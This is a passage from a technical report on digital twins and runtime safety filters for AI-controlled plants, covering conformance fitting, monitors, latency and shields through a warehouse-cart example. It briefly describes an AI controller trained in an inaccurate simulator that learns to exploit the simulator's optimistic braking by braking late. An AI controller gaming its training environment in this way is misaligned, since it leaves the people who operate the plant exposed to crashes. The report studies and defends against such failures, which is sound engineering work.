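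Messages between the plant and its twin can also arrive in the wrong order, even when the sensors and models are right. *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with TLA and Information Leakage Control* (Huang, Varshney and Willcox, 2024) checks for this problem in a drone whose twin estimates the damage to its wings and commands gentler or sharper turns. The paper describes the system in the Temporal Logic of Actions, a language for stating which steps a system may take. A program then tried every possible order of those steps. With two sensors, three manoeuvres and short message delays, the system had about 12.5 million distinct states, and one check took around 15 hours. With a third sensor, it took two days.

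The check exposed a design fault that let the drone carry out a backup command and then an outdated command from the twin with the same time stamp. Huang and colleagues fixed this by having the drone compare time stamps before it accepts a command. With a similar fault, the cart could accelerate on an instruction computed before the brakes came on. Huang and colleagues' main requirement is that drone and twin "eventually" synchronise, but it sets no deadline, so it doesn't limit how stale the data may be when a filter uses them.

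### Where and for how long the model must hold

An advance proof relies on the model across the whole operating range and for the life of the plant. The cart's braking rate must be at least 1 m/s² at every speed, with every load and on every part of the floor, in ten years as well as today. If the braking rate is lower in one corner of the warehouse, the proof no longer covers the cart there.

A runtime filter can use a much less accurate twin than a proof in advance can. For a cart at 1 m/s, it predicts at most 1.2 s ahead, up to 0.1 s for one cycle and 1.1 s for a stop, so a model that would be useless over ten minutes may be good enough. The prediction uses the cart's current load and the stretch of floor it is on, and the next measurement removes any accumulated position error.

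However, the short prediction describes an emergency stop, which the cart seldom makes. Most of the live data come from gentle driving and contain little information about how the brakes behave at full force, so a twin can match every measurement for weeks and still be wrong about the one manoeuvre the filter relies on.

The filter also depends on a terminal set or backup controller that engineers justified in advance. For example, a parked cart is safe only if it stays parked, and engineers can't check that with a 1.2 s prediction. If the floor slopes and the brakes slowly lose pressure, the cart may roll an hour later.

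Some of the advance work can move to runtime. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) presents a monitor for barrier certificates that are themselves neural networks. The monitor computes the region the plant could reach next and verifies the certificate only there, so engineers don't have to verify it beforehand over all states, including those the plant never visits. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computing. But the monitor must compute the region correctly, or the plant could leave it for states that haven't been checked.

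### Conformance

A safety guarantee proved for an inexact model also holds for the plant if the model predicts a range of behaviour wide enough to contain everything the plant does. Engineers call this property conformance.

The most useful version for safety is reachset conformance. Let Yₖ be the set of all measurable outputs, such as positions and speeds, that a system could produce at time step k. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, define a model as reachset-conformant if, for every step k and every allowed start and sequence of inputs,

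Yₖ(plant) ⊆ Yₖ(model)

If a verifier shows that Yₖ(model) contains no unsafe output at any step, the plant is also safe, because Yₖ(plant) is a part of that set. Conformance is also necessary if every safety result is to carry over from the model to the plant. If the plant could produce an output that the model rules out, a safety requirement could forbid that output, and the verifier would pass the model even though the plant could violate the requirement.

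To fit such a model, engineers can start with ordinary equations that describe typical behaviour. They then add uncertain terms wherever the equations might be wrong, for example to the braking rate, the delay or the sensor reading. Finally, a linear program finds the smallest ranges for these terms that make the model's predicted sets contain every measurement.

For the cart, the engineers might take a typical braking rate of 0.95 m/s² from the manufacturer and then measure three stops, at 0.91, 0.94 and 1.02 m/s². The largest deviation from the typical rate is 0.07 m/s², so the fitted range is 0.88 to 1.02 m/s². The filter has to use the lowest value, which raises the required gap at 1 m/s from 0.71 m to 0.79 m. The same range would determine how far a predictive safety filter tightens its limits.

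Wider ranges make the model safer but less useful. A range of 0.1 to 2 m/s² would probably contain every stop the cart ever makes, but the filter would then require more than 6 m of clearance at walking pace. The linear program therefore minimises the size of the predicted sets. For complicated plants, software can only approximate these sets, and Lützow and Althoff note that the verifier's approximation must be at least as conservative as the one used for fitting.

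### Why tests cannot prove it

Conformance covers everything the plant could do, but engineers have only the runs they recorded. The fourth stop could measure 0.80 m/s², outside the fitted range. Lützow and Althoff say that engineers can use finite samples to check conformance for the recorded cases, but not to prove it in general.

Statistics can provide a weaker guarantee. For the cart, a new stop falls outside the fitted range only if it deviates from 0.95 m/s² by more than all three earlier stops. If the four stops took place under the same conditions, each is equally likely to deviate most, so the chance of a miss is at most one in four. In general, if engineers fit d ranges to n test runs, the probability that the model contains a new run is on average at least

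1 − d/(n + 1)

The number of ranges, d, appears because each range can depend on one extreme run, so at most d of the n runs determine the result.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, November 2026) also bounds the risk that the recorded runs are unusually mild. For a pendulum model with five ranges, 500 runs are enough to guarantee that the model contains at least 95% of new runs, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the sample was misleading. Guaranteeing 98% takes about 1,160 runs. The paper tests the bounds on a simulated pendulum 5% longer than the one in the model. Of 2,400 fitted models, five covered fewer new runs than the 99% confidence bound guaranteed, while the theory allows 24.

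These percentages are far from what a dangerous plant needs. To cut the average chance of a miss to one in a million, the cart's owner would need 999,999 test stops for a single range. At 1,000 stops a day, that would take nearly three years, and the brakes would wear in the meantime. A miss doesn't always cause a crash, since the cart may have room to spare, but the safety proof doesn't cover a run with a miss.

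As with Cao and Bansal's filter, the bound covers only runs under the same conditions as the recorded ones, so a bound based on stops on a dry floor doesn't cover the first stop on a wet one. If engineers record only especially severe tests, the bound applies to more tests of that kind rather than to ordinary operation.

Reachset conformance compares outputs one time step at a time. That is enough to show that a cart never reaches the wall, but some requirements concern a whole sequence of events, such as "once the cart has slowed at the gate, it stays slow until it is through". For these, Lützow and colleagues fit models with trace conformance, which requires the model to be able to reproduce each recorded output sequence as a whole. Simulation conformance also requires it to reproduce the plant's states, so engineers have to measure those too.

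Simulation conformance most directly fits the induction proofs behind barrier certificates and terminal sets. Those proofs depend on where the plant can go in one step from any given state, and the fitting procedure likewise restarts the model from each measured state and checks the next state. The same linear program handles all three properties, with different constraints.

### Building the model from parts

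Few plant owners can test a whole facility thousands of times, but the makers of its pumps, valves and brakes can test each part. Lützow and colleagues' November paper on brakes proves that conformant models of the parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. The proof covers parts connected in series, in parallel and in feedback loops.

For two parts in series, the model of the first part predicts a set that contains that part's true output. If the model of the second part receives that whole set as input, its prediction also contains the second part's true output. In a feedback loop, a part's input depends on its own earlier outputs, so the same argument applies at each time step in turn.

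This saves a lot of testing. Ten components that each come in three versions can form 59,049 different facilities, but only 30 component models need to be fitted. The statistical guarantee for the whole facility uses the same formula, with d as the total number of ranges in all the parts. But the combined model is more cautious, because it allows every part to be at its worst at the same time, even if that never happens in practice. The test runs for each part must also resemble the conditions it will face inside the facility, so testing a pump only at constant pressure isn't enough for a plant where the pressure swings.

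Lützow and colleagues applied the method to the real car brake. They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h with cold, hot, wet and corroded surfaces. Ordinary models fitted to individual stops had clearly different parameters, and none matched all conditions. They then fitted one model with ranges to six of the stops, and its predictions contained the two they had held back.

Eight stops are enough to demonstrate the procedure, but they guarantee very little. With six fitted ranges and six runs, the formula gives an average coverage of at least 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Lützow and colleagues write that a practically useful guarantee would take considerably more tests and more varied braking commands. All eight stops used the same brake pressure, so repeating the same test would not extend the guarantee to gentler or harder stops.

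### Monitors that test the proof's assumptions

No test campaign can prove that the plant will always match the model, but engineers can keep checking while the plant runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a check from a model and its safety proof. The check is a formula that tests whether the model allows the change between two successive measurements. If it does, the proof still covers the plant; if not, a fallback action starts.

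Their example is a water tank with a maximum level m. The controller chooses a flow f, positive for filling and negative for draining, and chooses again within ε seconds. In the model, it can choose any flow between −1 litre a second and (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level. The tank can't overflow, because in ε seconds the level rises by at most ε·(m − x)/ε = m − x.

A monitor for this tank has to check that the chosen flow respects the limit and that the level then changes by the amount expected from that flow. In a 100-litre tank holding 99.5 litres, with a check every second, the controller may add at most 0.5 litres a second. If the controller chose 0.2 litres a second and the level rose by 0.6 litres in one second, the model cannot produce that change. Perhaps a valve is stuck or the sensor has failed. The mismatch shows that the proof no longer applies, though the monitor doesn't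 identify the cause.

The comparison of flows resembles the test in a Simplex switch. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors serve the same purpose as that switch but come with a proof that they are correct, and that they check the plant's behaviour as well as the controller's decisions. They need no knowledge of the controller. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) gives the monitor's formula for a simplified car that can change its speed instantly. The monitor accepts a new speed if the car would still be short of the obstacle at the end of the cycle.

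Real sensor readings never match an equation exactly, so a monitor that required perfect agreement would trigger constantly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state engineers can only partly measure. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) carry the proof through to the program that runs on the machine, and they tested that program on a robot. Safety then depends on whether the physical model is accurate, which the monitors check as the robot moves.

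On the cart, such a monitor would detect the weak brakes, because 0.1 s of full braking should reduce the speed by 0.1 m/s but reduces it by only 0.08. But the monitor can make this comparison only once the cart is braking fully. Until then, every measurement agrees with the model. In the opening example, the cart is by that point 0.50 m from the wall at 1.02 m/s and needs 0.65 m to stop, so no fallback can prevent a collision. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers can't monitor every verified property at runtime. The strength of brakes that are not in use is one example.

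Mitsch and Platzer promise a safe fallback only if the plant's deviation from the model has a known bound, and only a best effort otherwise. The owner therefore needs a safety margin as well as a monitor. If the filter had assumed from the beginning that the brakes might deliver only 0.8 m/s², the fallback would have had enough room. The owner can also have each cart brake fully in an open area at the start of every shift, so that the monitor can measure its braking while a failure is still harmless.

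### Recalibration while the plant runs

A twin can also use such measurements to correct itself. Lützow and colleagues describe a way to update the fitted ranges without going back to the old data. If W is the old set of uncertain values and W′ the new one, W′ must account for all the new measurements and contain λW, which is W scaled by a factor λ between 0 and 1. The ranges can only grow when λ = 1, which suits a plant that hasn't changed, while λ = 0 discards the old data, which suits a plant that has changed completely.

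On the test bench, researchers doubled the gain of the pressure controller, so the brakes responded faster. Between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the next stop, the pressure fell outside the range the old model predicted. After they updated the ranges with λ = 0.99, the new model's ranges contained the pressure throughout the stop. One stop provides too little data for a statistical guarantee about the changed brake. Until enough new data arrive, they recommend using engineering judgment to widen the ranges and repeating the safety analysis.

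Widening the ranges makes the twin more accurate, but it can invalidate the filter's proof that a valid plan always exists, because the proof assumes the same model in every cycle. Suppose the cart is 0.6 m from the wall at 1 m/s and the twin's range for the braking rate starts at 0.88 m/s². The cart needs at most 0.57 m to stop, so the filter has a valid plan. After processing the last test stop, the twin lowers the bottom of the range to 0.80 m/s². The cart now needs up to 0.625 m, so the filter has no valid plan, even though the AI controller made no error.

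A terminal set can fail in the same way. The set of states where the gap is at least v²/(2 × 0.88) is invariant under full braking if the brakes deliver 0.88 m/s² or more. If they deliver only 0.80 m/s², the cart can leave that set, so plans that end in it no longer guarantee safety. A terminal set that contains only parked carts remains valid when the braking rate is recalibrated, because a cart parked on a level floor stays still whatever the exact braking rate. But it requires a longer prediction, as the examples of predictive filters showed.

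By contrast, the mathematical argument still holds when the ranges are narrowed, because a plan that was safe for every braking rate from 0.80 to 1.02 m/s² is also safe for every rate from 0.90 to 1.02. But if the new range is wrong, perhaps because the last hundred stops were all on a dry floor, the filter starts to allow actions from which the real cart can't recover.

Owners could therefore let automatic updates make the filter more cautious at once, with enough spare room for the cart to absorb the change, but should require a person to approve any update that makes it less cautious. Engineers can also prove the backup controller and terminal set for a wide range, such as 0.7 to 1.1 m/s², and let the twin adjust its estimate only within that range. If the estimate falls below 0.7, the cart should stop and go to the workshop. Proving for a wide range makes the cart somewhat less efficient,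 but routine recalibration then doesn't void the proof.

### One twin for training, proof and protection

An accurate twin is expensive, so an owner will be tempted to use the same one to train the AI controller, to supply the equations for the safety proof, and to run the filter that checks actions at runtime. All three protections then depend on the same model, and one wrong number in it can make them all fail.

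Suppose the shared twin has a braking rate of 1.0 m/s² and the real cart has 0.8. Training rewards short journeys, so the AI controller learns to brake as late as the simulated cart allows. The verifier uses the same rate and concludes that the cart always stops in time. At runtime, the filter also predicts that the cart will stop in time and allows the action. Their agreement adds no evidence about the real brakes, because nobody checked the twin's braking rate against the real cart.

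Training a controller in a faulty twin makes the twin's errors more likely to matter. The controller gains time by braking late, so it spends more of its journeys where the twin is too optimistic. A controller trained elsewhere might leave enough extra room that the error never matters. Adding more models doesn't help much if they learn from the same data. In Cao and Bansal's experiment with the slippery zone, several networks made similar wrong predictions, so their agreement was misleading.

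A twin can supply both the data that a runtime check uses and the controller that takes over when the check fails. *Contract-Based Runtime Monitoring for a Smart House Digital Twin*, by Naeem, Seceleanu and Seceleanu, describes a small prototype that connects a temperature sensor, a fan, a warning light and a buzzer to a neural-network twin. A program checks rules such as "above 30 °C, the fan must be on". If the temperature reading jumps implausibly or goes missing, the twin's predicted temperature replaces it. If the physical controller breaks a rule, the twin's copy of that controller takes over. When Naeem and colleagues introduced faults, the program detected them within one measurement.

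The twin predicts the temperature from the last three values and has no input for the fan. If the sensor fails while the fan is running, the prediction can't properly account for the cooling, and the controller then acts on that prediction. Naeem and colleagues attribute part of the error they observed to the missing input and plan to add it. The backup controller learned from the physical controller's recorded decisions, so it can stand in when the hardware breaks but will probably repeat any mistake in the original design.

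An owner can keep the benefits of a shared twin if at least one check uses separate evidence. For the cart, the maintenance team could measure the braking rate in regular test stops and give the filter the lowest value they expect, regardless of the value in the training simulator. Training could also vary the braking rate between runs, so that the controller no longer gains by braking late. Simple physical rules also help, such as Naeem and Seceleanu's rule that a boiler must cool when its burner does. That rule came from knowledge of boilers rather than from the twin's training data, so it could expose what the network had failed to learn.

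## How fast the twin must answer

Suppose the twin has the right braking rate, but its decisions take 0.3 s to reach the wheels. The cart is 0.71 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s. If the brakes responded immediately, it would have just enough room to accelerate until the next check, 0.1 s later, and then stop, so the filter keeps letting it accelerate. At the next check, the filter orders full braking, but the brakes respond 0.3 s later. By then the cart is 0.23 m from the wall at 1.4 m/s and needs 0.98 m to stop. It hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

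Latency is the time from measuring the plant's state to the moment the checked action takes effect. Engineers can allow for it by changing one number in the cart's rule, D, which is the longest time the cart can keep accelerating after a measurement that passes the test. D is one cycle of 0.1 s without latency, and 0.4 s with a latency of 0.3 s. This increases the gap the cart needs at 1 m/s from 0.71 m to 1.46 m, of which it covers 0.48 m while accelerating and 0.98 m while stopping. If the brakes have also weakened to 0.8 m/s², the cart needs about 1.71 m. Latency alone adds 0.75 m, five times as much as the weak brakes alone.

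### Where the time goes

A check has several stages, and its latency is the sum of the times they take. The table divides the cart's 0.3 s among these stages, using invented but plausible figures for the longest time each could take.

| Stage | What happens | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A scanner measures the gap, and software filters out noise | 40 ms |
| Transmission | The measurement waits in a queue and crosses the radio link | 60 ms |
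| Updating the twin | The measurement corrects the twin's position and speed | 20 ms |
| Simulation or optimisation | The twin simulates the proposed action and the stop after it | 90 ms |
| Decision | The filter accepts or replaces the action and sends the result back | 60 ms |
| Actuation | The motors or brakes respond | 30 ms |

*Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (Sajid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a timestamp at every boundary between stages, so that engineers can see which stage takes the most time. A faster radio helps little if other stages cause most of the delay. The simulation may be quick, since the backup-based filters that Kim and colleagues compared took 1 to 28 ms on average.

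Moving the cart's twin on board would remove both radio links and save 120 ms, reducing the required gap from 1.46 m to 1.14 m. But if the simulation takes three times as long on the cart's smaller computer, the move would add 60 ms overall.

*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) lists slow sampling, the inertia of large motors and waiting for other machines to finish as delays that are easy to overlook. It also lists deliberate delays, such as the safety verification that chemical plants often run before they start a change. Checking an action on a digital twin is a deliberate delay too, so the check uses up some of the safety margin.

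### Why the average is not enough

Suppose the cart's filter usually answers at once, but one answer in a thousand takes 0.3 s. The average latency is then only 0.3 ms, but at ten checks a second, a late answer comes about every 100 s. If one comes when the cart is accelerating 0.71 m from the wall, the cart crashes as in the opening example. Sajid and colleagues therefore treat average latency as useful for planning capacity but not for certifying a safety-critical loop.

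Real computing times do vary this much. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter on a one-tenth-scale racing car, allowing it 25 ms of each 50 ms cycle. At 1 m/s, a check on the car's own computer took 9.4 ms on average. The longest check in each one-minute run averaged 31.6 ms over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 ms, so at least one check probably took longer than the whole 50 ms cycle. The filter missed 0.03% of its deadlines, which at 20 checks a second is about one every three minutes. On the laptop that ran the simulations, it missed 2.8%, or about one every two seconds.

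The twin could take longer to answer than the longest time observed so far. Musau and colleagues consider the true maximum prohibitively hard to establish for their software, which runs on ordinary Linux. A real-time operating system would have let them assign priorities and enforce time limits.

### Delay in an advance proof

An advance proof adds no checking time while the plant runs, but its model must include the time the controller takes to compute an action and the time the plant takes to respond. If the cart's network needs 20 ms and its brakes 30 ms, a proof for a 0.1 s cycle must use D = 0.15 s, which raises the required gap at 1 m/s from 0.71 m to 0.82 m.

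Larsen and Zimmermann show how delay can determine whether any safe controller exists. In their example, a box on a conveyor belt passes four stations and stays at each for 8 to 10 s. A piston must push the box off while it is at the last station. The controller can schedule a push 13 or 22 s ahead. After reaching the second station, the box takes at most 20 s to arrive at the last one and at least 24 s to leave it. A push scheduled 22 s ahead when the box reaches the second station therefore always works.

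If the box may stay at each station for only 6 s, it can leave the last station after 18 s, before its latest arrival time of 20 s, so no moment is certain to be right any more. Scheduling from the third station doesn't help either, because the safe period from there is 10 to 12 s and the shorter delay is 13 s. Larsen and Zimmermann conclude that no strategy works. A strategy would work with a delay of 11 s.

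They also prove that the general problem is undecidable if there is no limit on how many commands can be pending at once. With a fixed limit, existing verification software can solve it, though the time needed may grow doubly exponentially. A facility usually has such a limit. For instance, with a latency of 0.3 s and a cycle of 0.1 s, the cart never has more than three commands pending.

### When a crude twin is better

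Suppose the engineers can choose between two twins for the cart. The crude twin answers with no noticeable delay but gives the braking rate only as between 0.8 and 1 m/s², so the filter has to use 0.8. The accurate twin gives the exact rate, 1 m/s², but takes 0.3 s to answer. At 1 m/s the cart needs 0.86 m with the crude twin and 1.46 m with the accurate one, so the crude twin is better.

With braking rate and top acceleration both 1 m/s², the rule simplifies to a required gap of v²/2 + 2vD + D². Setting this equal to the crude twin's requirement gives the longest wait that the extra accuracy justifies, which is 36 ms at 0.5 m/s, 67 ms at 1 m/s and 127 ms at 2 m/s. The wait can be longer on a faster cart because uncertainty about the brakes adds distance roughly in proportion to the square of the speed, while latency adds distance roughly in proportion to the speed.

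The crude twin must still be conformant, and it can be too crude to be useful. When Musau and colleagues widened the ranges of their simulated car's parameters by 20%, the filter left a learned controller in charge 63% of the time, down from 80%. When they widened the ranges by 45%, the share fell to 38%, and it was under 2% when the car also had to estimate its own position.

Owners seldom have to choose between speed and accuracy, because the quantities that take long to estimate usually change slowly. Brakes, for example, wear over weeks, so a slow, accurate twin can estimate their strength in the background and send the fast filter a new number every few minutes. The twin's latency then does not affect D.

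### Twins in the cloud and at the edge

Many digital twins run on remote servers. In *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work*, Kaarlela, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report round-trip times for three separately built systems that people operated through the cloud to machine parts, polish surfaces and take apart car batteries. A message's round trip took between 431 ms and 1.6 s, and the average was 563 ms. Most trips must have been close to the minimum, so a filter designed for the average could look reliable for a long time.

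A twin at the edge, on a computer close to the plant, can be much faster. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (Quan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real car connected by radio to a simulation on a nearby workstation. The car's data arrived in under 50 ms. When the workstation also exchanged data with a cloud server, the total delay was 100 to 300 ms, and with all the simulation in the cloud, it was 400 to 1,000 ms. The network links listed for the all-cloud version add up to at most 345 ms, so much of the delay must come from elsewhere, perhaps from producing and streaming the images.

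The next table uses these measurements as the cart's latency and adds one cycle of 0.1 s to get D.

| Where the twin runs | Measured delay | Gap the cart needs at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby workstation, Quan and colleagues | Under 100 ms, if the return is as fast | Up to 0.94 m |
| Workstation and cloud, Quan and colleagues | 100–300 ms | 0.94–1.46 m |
| Cloud only, Quan and colleagues | 400–1,000 ms | 1.75–3.91 m |
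| Cloud, Kaarlela and colleagues | 431–1,600 ms | 1.84–6.79 m |

These gaps are optimistic estimates. Quan and colleagues measured under ideal conditions and left lost and irregular messages for later work. Kaarlela and colleagues measured only communication, so a simulation would add to the delay. But much of the 6.79 m allows for the cart speeding up while it waits. If an onboard device limits the cart to 1 m/s, 2.2 m is enough.

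Whether such delays matter depends on how quickly the plant can become unsafe. A car at 20 m/s travels 32 m in 1.6 s. Alshiekh and colleagues' 100-litre water tank gains at most 3.2 litres in that time, so the shield would only have to close the valve slightly earlier. In Saad Saoud's simulated buildings, 1.6 s is less than a thousandth of the 45 minutes the air takes to respond. A remote twin could therefore check the ventilation of a building or, with a small extra margin, the level of a tank, but it should not be used to decide when a cart brakes.

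A single plant can also need both speeds. *Physical AI* describes combining slow task planning with rapid corrections when a robot touches something, which works as long as the two remain consistent. Kaarlela and colleagues divide their factory similarly. Cloud services handle scheduling, while a safety monitor close to the machines enforces safe speeds and distances. When the AI controller is unsure, a remote operator takes over, so safety also depends on how fast that person reacts. A robot with a stuck screw can pause until the operator is ready, but a slow response can cause a crash if a cart is heading for a wall.

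### Predicting the state when the action takes effect

The 1.46 m rule assumes the cart accelerates fully throughout the delay, which it usually doesn't. The filter has a record of the commands it has already sent, so it can simulate those first to find where the cart will be when the new action takes effect, and then test the new action from there.

Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and the commands for the next 0.3 s all hold that speed. When the new action takes effect, the cart will be 0.3 m closer to the wall and will still need the usual 0.71 m, so a measured gap of 1.01 m is enough. The required gap falls to 0.65 m if the pending commands are all full braking, and is again 1.46 m if they are all full acceleration.

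Quan and colleagues use a simpler prediction to keep their simulated car in step with the real one. The car sends its position, heading, speed and rate of turn ten times a second. For each image, the program calculates how old the latest data are, adds a fixed allowance for remaining delays, and moves the simulated car forward by that total time at constant speed and rate of turn. At the eight moments they report, the simulated and real positions differed by 0.8 to 3.6 cm.

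Constant speed is a poor assumption in an emergency. If a car brakes at 6 m/s², a constant-speed prediction of its position is off by 27 cm after 0.3 s. A safety filter should instead predict from the pending commands and add a disturbance margin that grows with the delay.

The filter's action must also take effect at a predictable time. If the latency varies between 0.1 and 0.3 s, the cart can hold early answers until 0.3 s have passed to keep the delay constant. This works only if the latency never exceeds 0.3 s, because a later action would start from a state the twin didn't predict.

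### Bounds that are valid whenever the computation stops

Some computations give a usable answer early and improve it if time allows. Musau and colleagues built their racing car's filter on such a method, which earlier researchers had developed for small onboard computers. In every cycle, the program does the following:

1. Compute a chain of boxes that contains every position the car could reach in the next second if it keeps carrying out the proposed action.
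2. Check whether any box touches a wall, an obstacle or the area where another car could be.
3. Estimate how long a repeat with time steps half as long would take. If it fits into the remaining time, repeat the calculation. Otherwise, return the latest result.

The first pass uses only ten large boxes, so it may raise a false alarm. As in an advance proof, loose boxes can't make a "safe" result wrong. That result is therefore valid after any completed pass, and more time only removes false alarms. The method assumes that at least one pass finishes before the deadline. The program never returns an unfinished pass, so it sometimes misses the deadline.

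In simulated races, switching to a backup whenever the boxes touched something eliminated all collisions for a path-following controller. A learned controller that steered by camera still collided in some races. In one setting, at 0.5 m/s, a controller that heads for the widest gap had no collisions without the filter but collided in all five runs with it. Nobody had verified the backup. It drives at no more than 0.3 m/s, so the other cars, which drive at 0.5 m/s, may have run into it. The boxes also show only what happens if the proposed action continues for a second, so they don't prove that the backup could still prevent a crash afterwards. Predicting further ahead eliminated the remaining collisions but left the backup in control much more of the time.

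### Shields for delayed observations

Engineers can also build the delay into a shield's table of safe actions. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the shield sees the plant as it was a fixed number of steps ago. The shield stores the actions sent to the plant since then, and allows a new action only if it is safe in every state that the stored actions could have led to.

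With a delay of one step, the shield never lets the cart in the grid example go faster than speed 1. Without the delay, a cart at speed 1 could accelerate to speed 2 if it had five free cells ahead. With the delay, the cart may use up two of those cells before the command takes effect, so it needs seven. The track has at most six free cells.

The table now needs an entry for every combination of a state and pending actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues keep the table manageable by solving the problem for one step of delay, then two, and so on. A state that isn't safe with a short delay can't be safe with a longer one, so the program drops it before the next round.

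They tested the shields in a driving simulator with steps of 0.5 s. In one scenario, a car approaches a crossing while pedestrians, who can move 1 m per step, may walk towards it. Computing the shield took 0.8 s without delay and 119 s with a delay of three steps, which is acceptable because it is done in advance. With longer delays, the shield made the car brake earlier. In another scenario, where two cars meet at a junction, the shield often switched on and off several times because it guards against the other car's worst possible behaviour, which seldom occurred. The tests produced no violations in either scenario. In the pedestrian scenario, though, rounding errors sometimes put the car in a state for which the table had no safe action, so the proof did not fully cover the simulation.

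When the shield has to replace an action, it can favor actions that lead to states that tolerate long delays or to states that are many steps from danger. These criteria can differ: Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, constructs a case in which a state tolerates an arbitrarily long delay although danger is only a fixed number of steps away. Similarly, a cart parked right next to a wall stays safe however late its information is, as long as it doesn't move. In the tests, choosing by distance from danger led to almost as few interventions as choosing by delay tolerance and took less computing.

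These shields assume that observations arrive in order and are never delayed by more than the chosen number of steps. A shield built for delays of up to three steps loses its guarantee if an observation arrives four steps late.

### Starting the next computation in time

When a filter is slow to solve its optimisation problem, the old action stays in force while the solver runs, and the new action fits the state the plant was in when the solver started. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, October 2026) presents a filter that deals with both problems for plants with linear equations.

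Ogri and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft approaching a target, with a solver that needs at most 0.05 s. The filter uses a control barrier function, and each action meets the barrier condition with some margin. They calculate that this margin can shrink by at most 0.0067 in 0.05 s, so the filter starts a new computation while the current action still has a margin of at least 0.0067. The new action must have a margin of at least 0.0144 when the solver computes it, because it may lose 0.0067 before it takes effect and needs another 0.0067 to stay valid during the following computation. The rest is a small reserve.

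Between computations, two counters determine when the next one starts. One fills up as the spare amount runs low, and the other as the current action drifts from the one the main controller requests. In a simulated 120 s approach, the filter solved its problem 142 times, compared with 2,401 times for a filter with the same margin that ran every 0.05 s. Only four of the 142 were for safety. A third filter ran every 0.05 s without the margin and briefly violated the barrier condition, though the spacecraft stayed within its limits.

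The method requires a known maximum solving time and a plant strong enough to provide the margin. This spacecraft's thrusters can guarantee a margin of 0.0163 in every safe state, which is barely enough. By the same formula, no setting would be valid if the solver needed more than about 57 ms. The proof also assumes that the filter measures the state exactly.

### Turning distance into time

A safety margin in metres doesn't show whether a computation will finish in time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a car whose certificate is valid for another 19 ms when a new one takes 20 ms to compute. A program that checks only whether the certificate is valid now will start the computation and finish too late.

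Malik's method, published in August 2026, converts the margin into time before the plant runs. If a margin h can shrink no faster than α(h) per second, it lasts at least as long as the integral of 1/α from the lowest permitted margin up to its present value. For the cart, the calculation is short enough to do by solving the gap rule for D:

D = √(d + v²/2) − v

When the cart is 2 m from the wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s, D is 0.58 s. The cart can accelerate fully for that long and still stop before the wall.

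Suppose the scheduler runs every 20 ms and a new control action takes up to 50 ms to compute. The scheduler starts the computation when the current certificate has 90 ms left, enough for the computation and two cycles. If only 20 ms remain and no replacement has arrived, it switches to the fallback.

In simulations of a car following another, two rules based only on distance reacted too late and let the car get closer than its minimum distance. The time limit kept the car at least 0.44 m outside that distance, the same result as a method that simulated the car's motion at every check. Checking the time limit took 2 µs on a small processor, compared with 121 µs for the simulation. This difference hardly matters for a single car, since 121 µs is less than 1% of a 20 ms cycle. It would matter more for a plant whose equations take long to simulate.

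The proof assumes a maximum computing time, but safety depends on it less than in the other methods. If a computation takes too long, the certificate expires and the fallback takes over. The assumptions about the fallback are shakier, because it must take effect instantly and work in every state where the scheduler might use it. Malik's formula also holds only if the car closes in more slowly as the gap shrinks, and the controller must be designed to ensure this even when the car in front brakes hard.

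### Answers with an expiry time

Sajid and colleagues propose that a remote twin send each answer with a timestamp, the version of the model that produced it, its uncertainty and the period for which it is valid. Before acting on an answer, the robot checks its age and uncertainty against limits set for that action. If the answer fails either check, the robot discards it and relies on its own sensors or a cautious local controller. A robot can use older data to plan a route than to avoid a collision, and the twin needs more frequent updates near hazards than in steady driving.

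The cart could stamp each measurement with its own clock, and the twin could return the stamp with its permission, so the two clocks don't have to agree. If the measurement was 2 m at 1 m/s, the permission lasts 0.58 s from the stamp, less the time the brakes take to respond. If it arrives after 0.3 s, the cart can use it for up to another 0.28 s. If no newer permission arrives by then, the cart brakes by itself. The cart ignores a message that takes 1.6 s because the permission has already expired.

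The guarantee then doesn't require a maximum network delay, because the cart enforces its own limit. The cart's clock and brakes still have to work, and the permission must be based on a correct measurement and braking rate. Sajid and colleagues have not tested the expiry rule. Their simulation of 20 to 50 robots measures how well the robots share radio and computing capacity, and they list fallback from an out-of-date twin as an unsolved problem.

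A slow network now reduces productivity instead of safety. Kaarlela and colleagues measured an average delay of 563 ms. With that delay and a 0.1 s cycle, each permission has to last about 0.66 s to avoid frequent stops. At 1 m from the wall, that limits the cart to 0.37 m/s, whereas it could drive at 1.2 m/s with an instant onboard check.

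## Evidence from industrial plants and other facilities

Researchers have tested safety switches and filters on real rovers, model cars and fighter aircraft, but there is less evidence from industrial plants. Purdue's PUR-1 reactor has a live digital twin, but the twin does not yet control the reactor. Three newer systems, for a waterworks, a salt-cooled reactor and a power grid, check an AI's proposed actions before they take effect, but none has yet acted on real industrial equipment.

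### A water works whose twin has a veto

Waterworks control their pumps and valves over a computer network. If the network's addresses never change, an intruder has unlimited time to map it, so one defence is to change them every few minutes. But each change can briefly delay commands or lose them. If a valve was due to move just then, it may stay in the wrong position until the controller's next cycle, half a second later.

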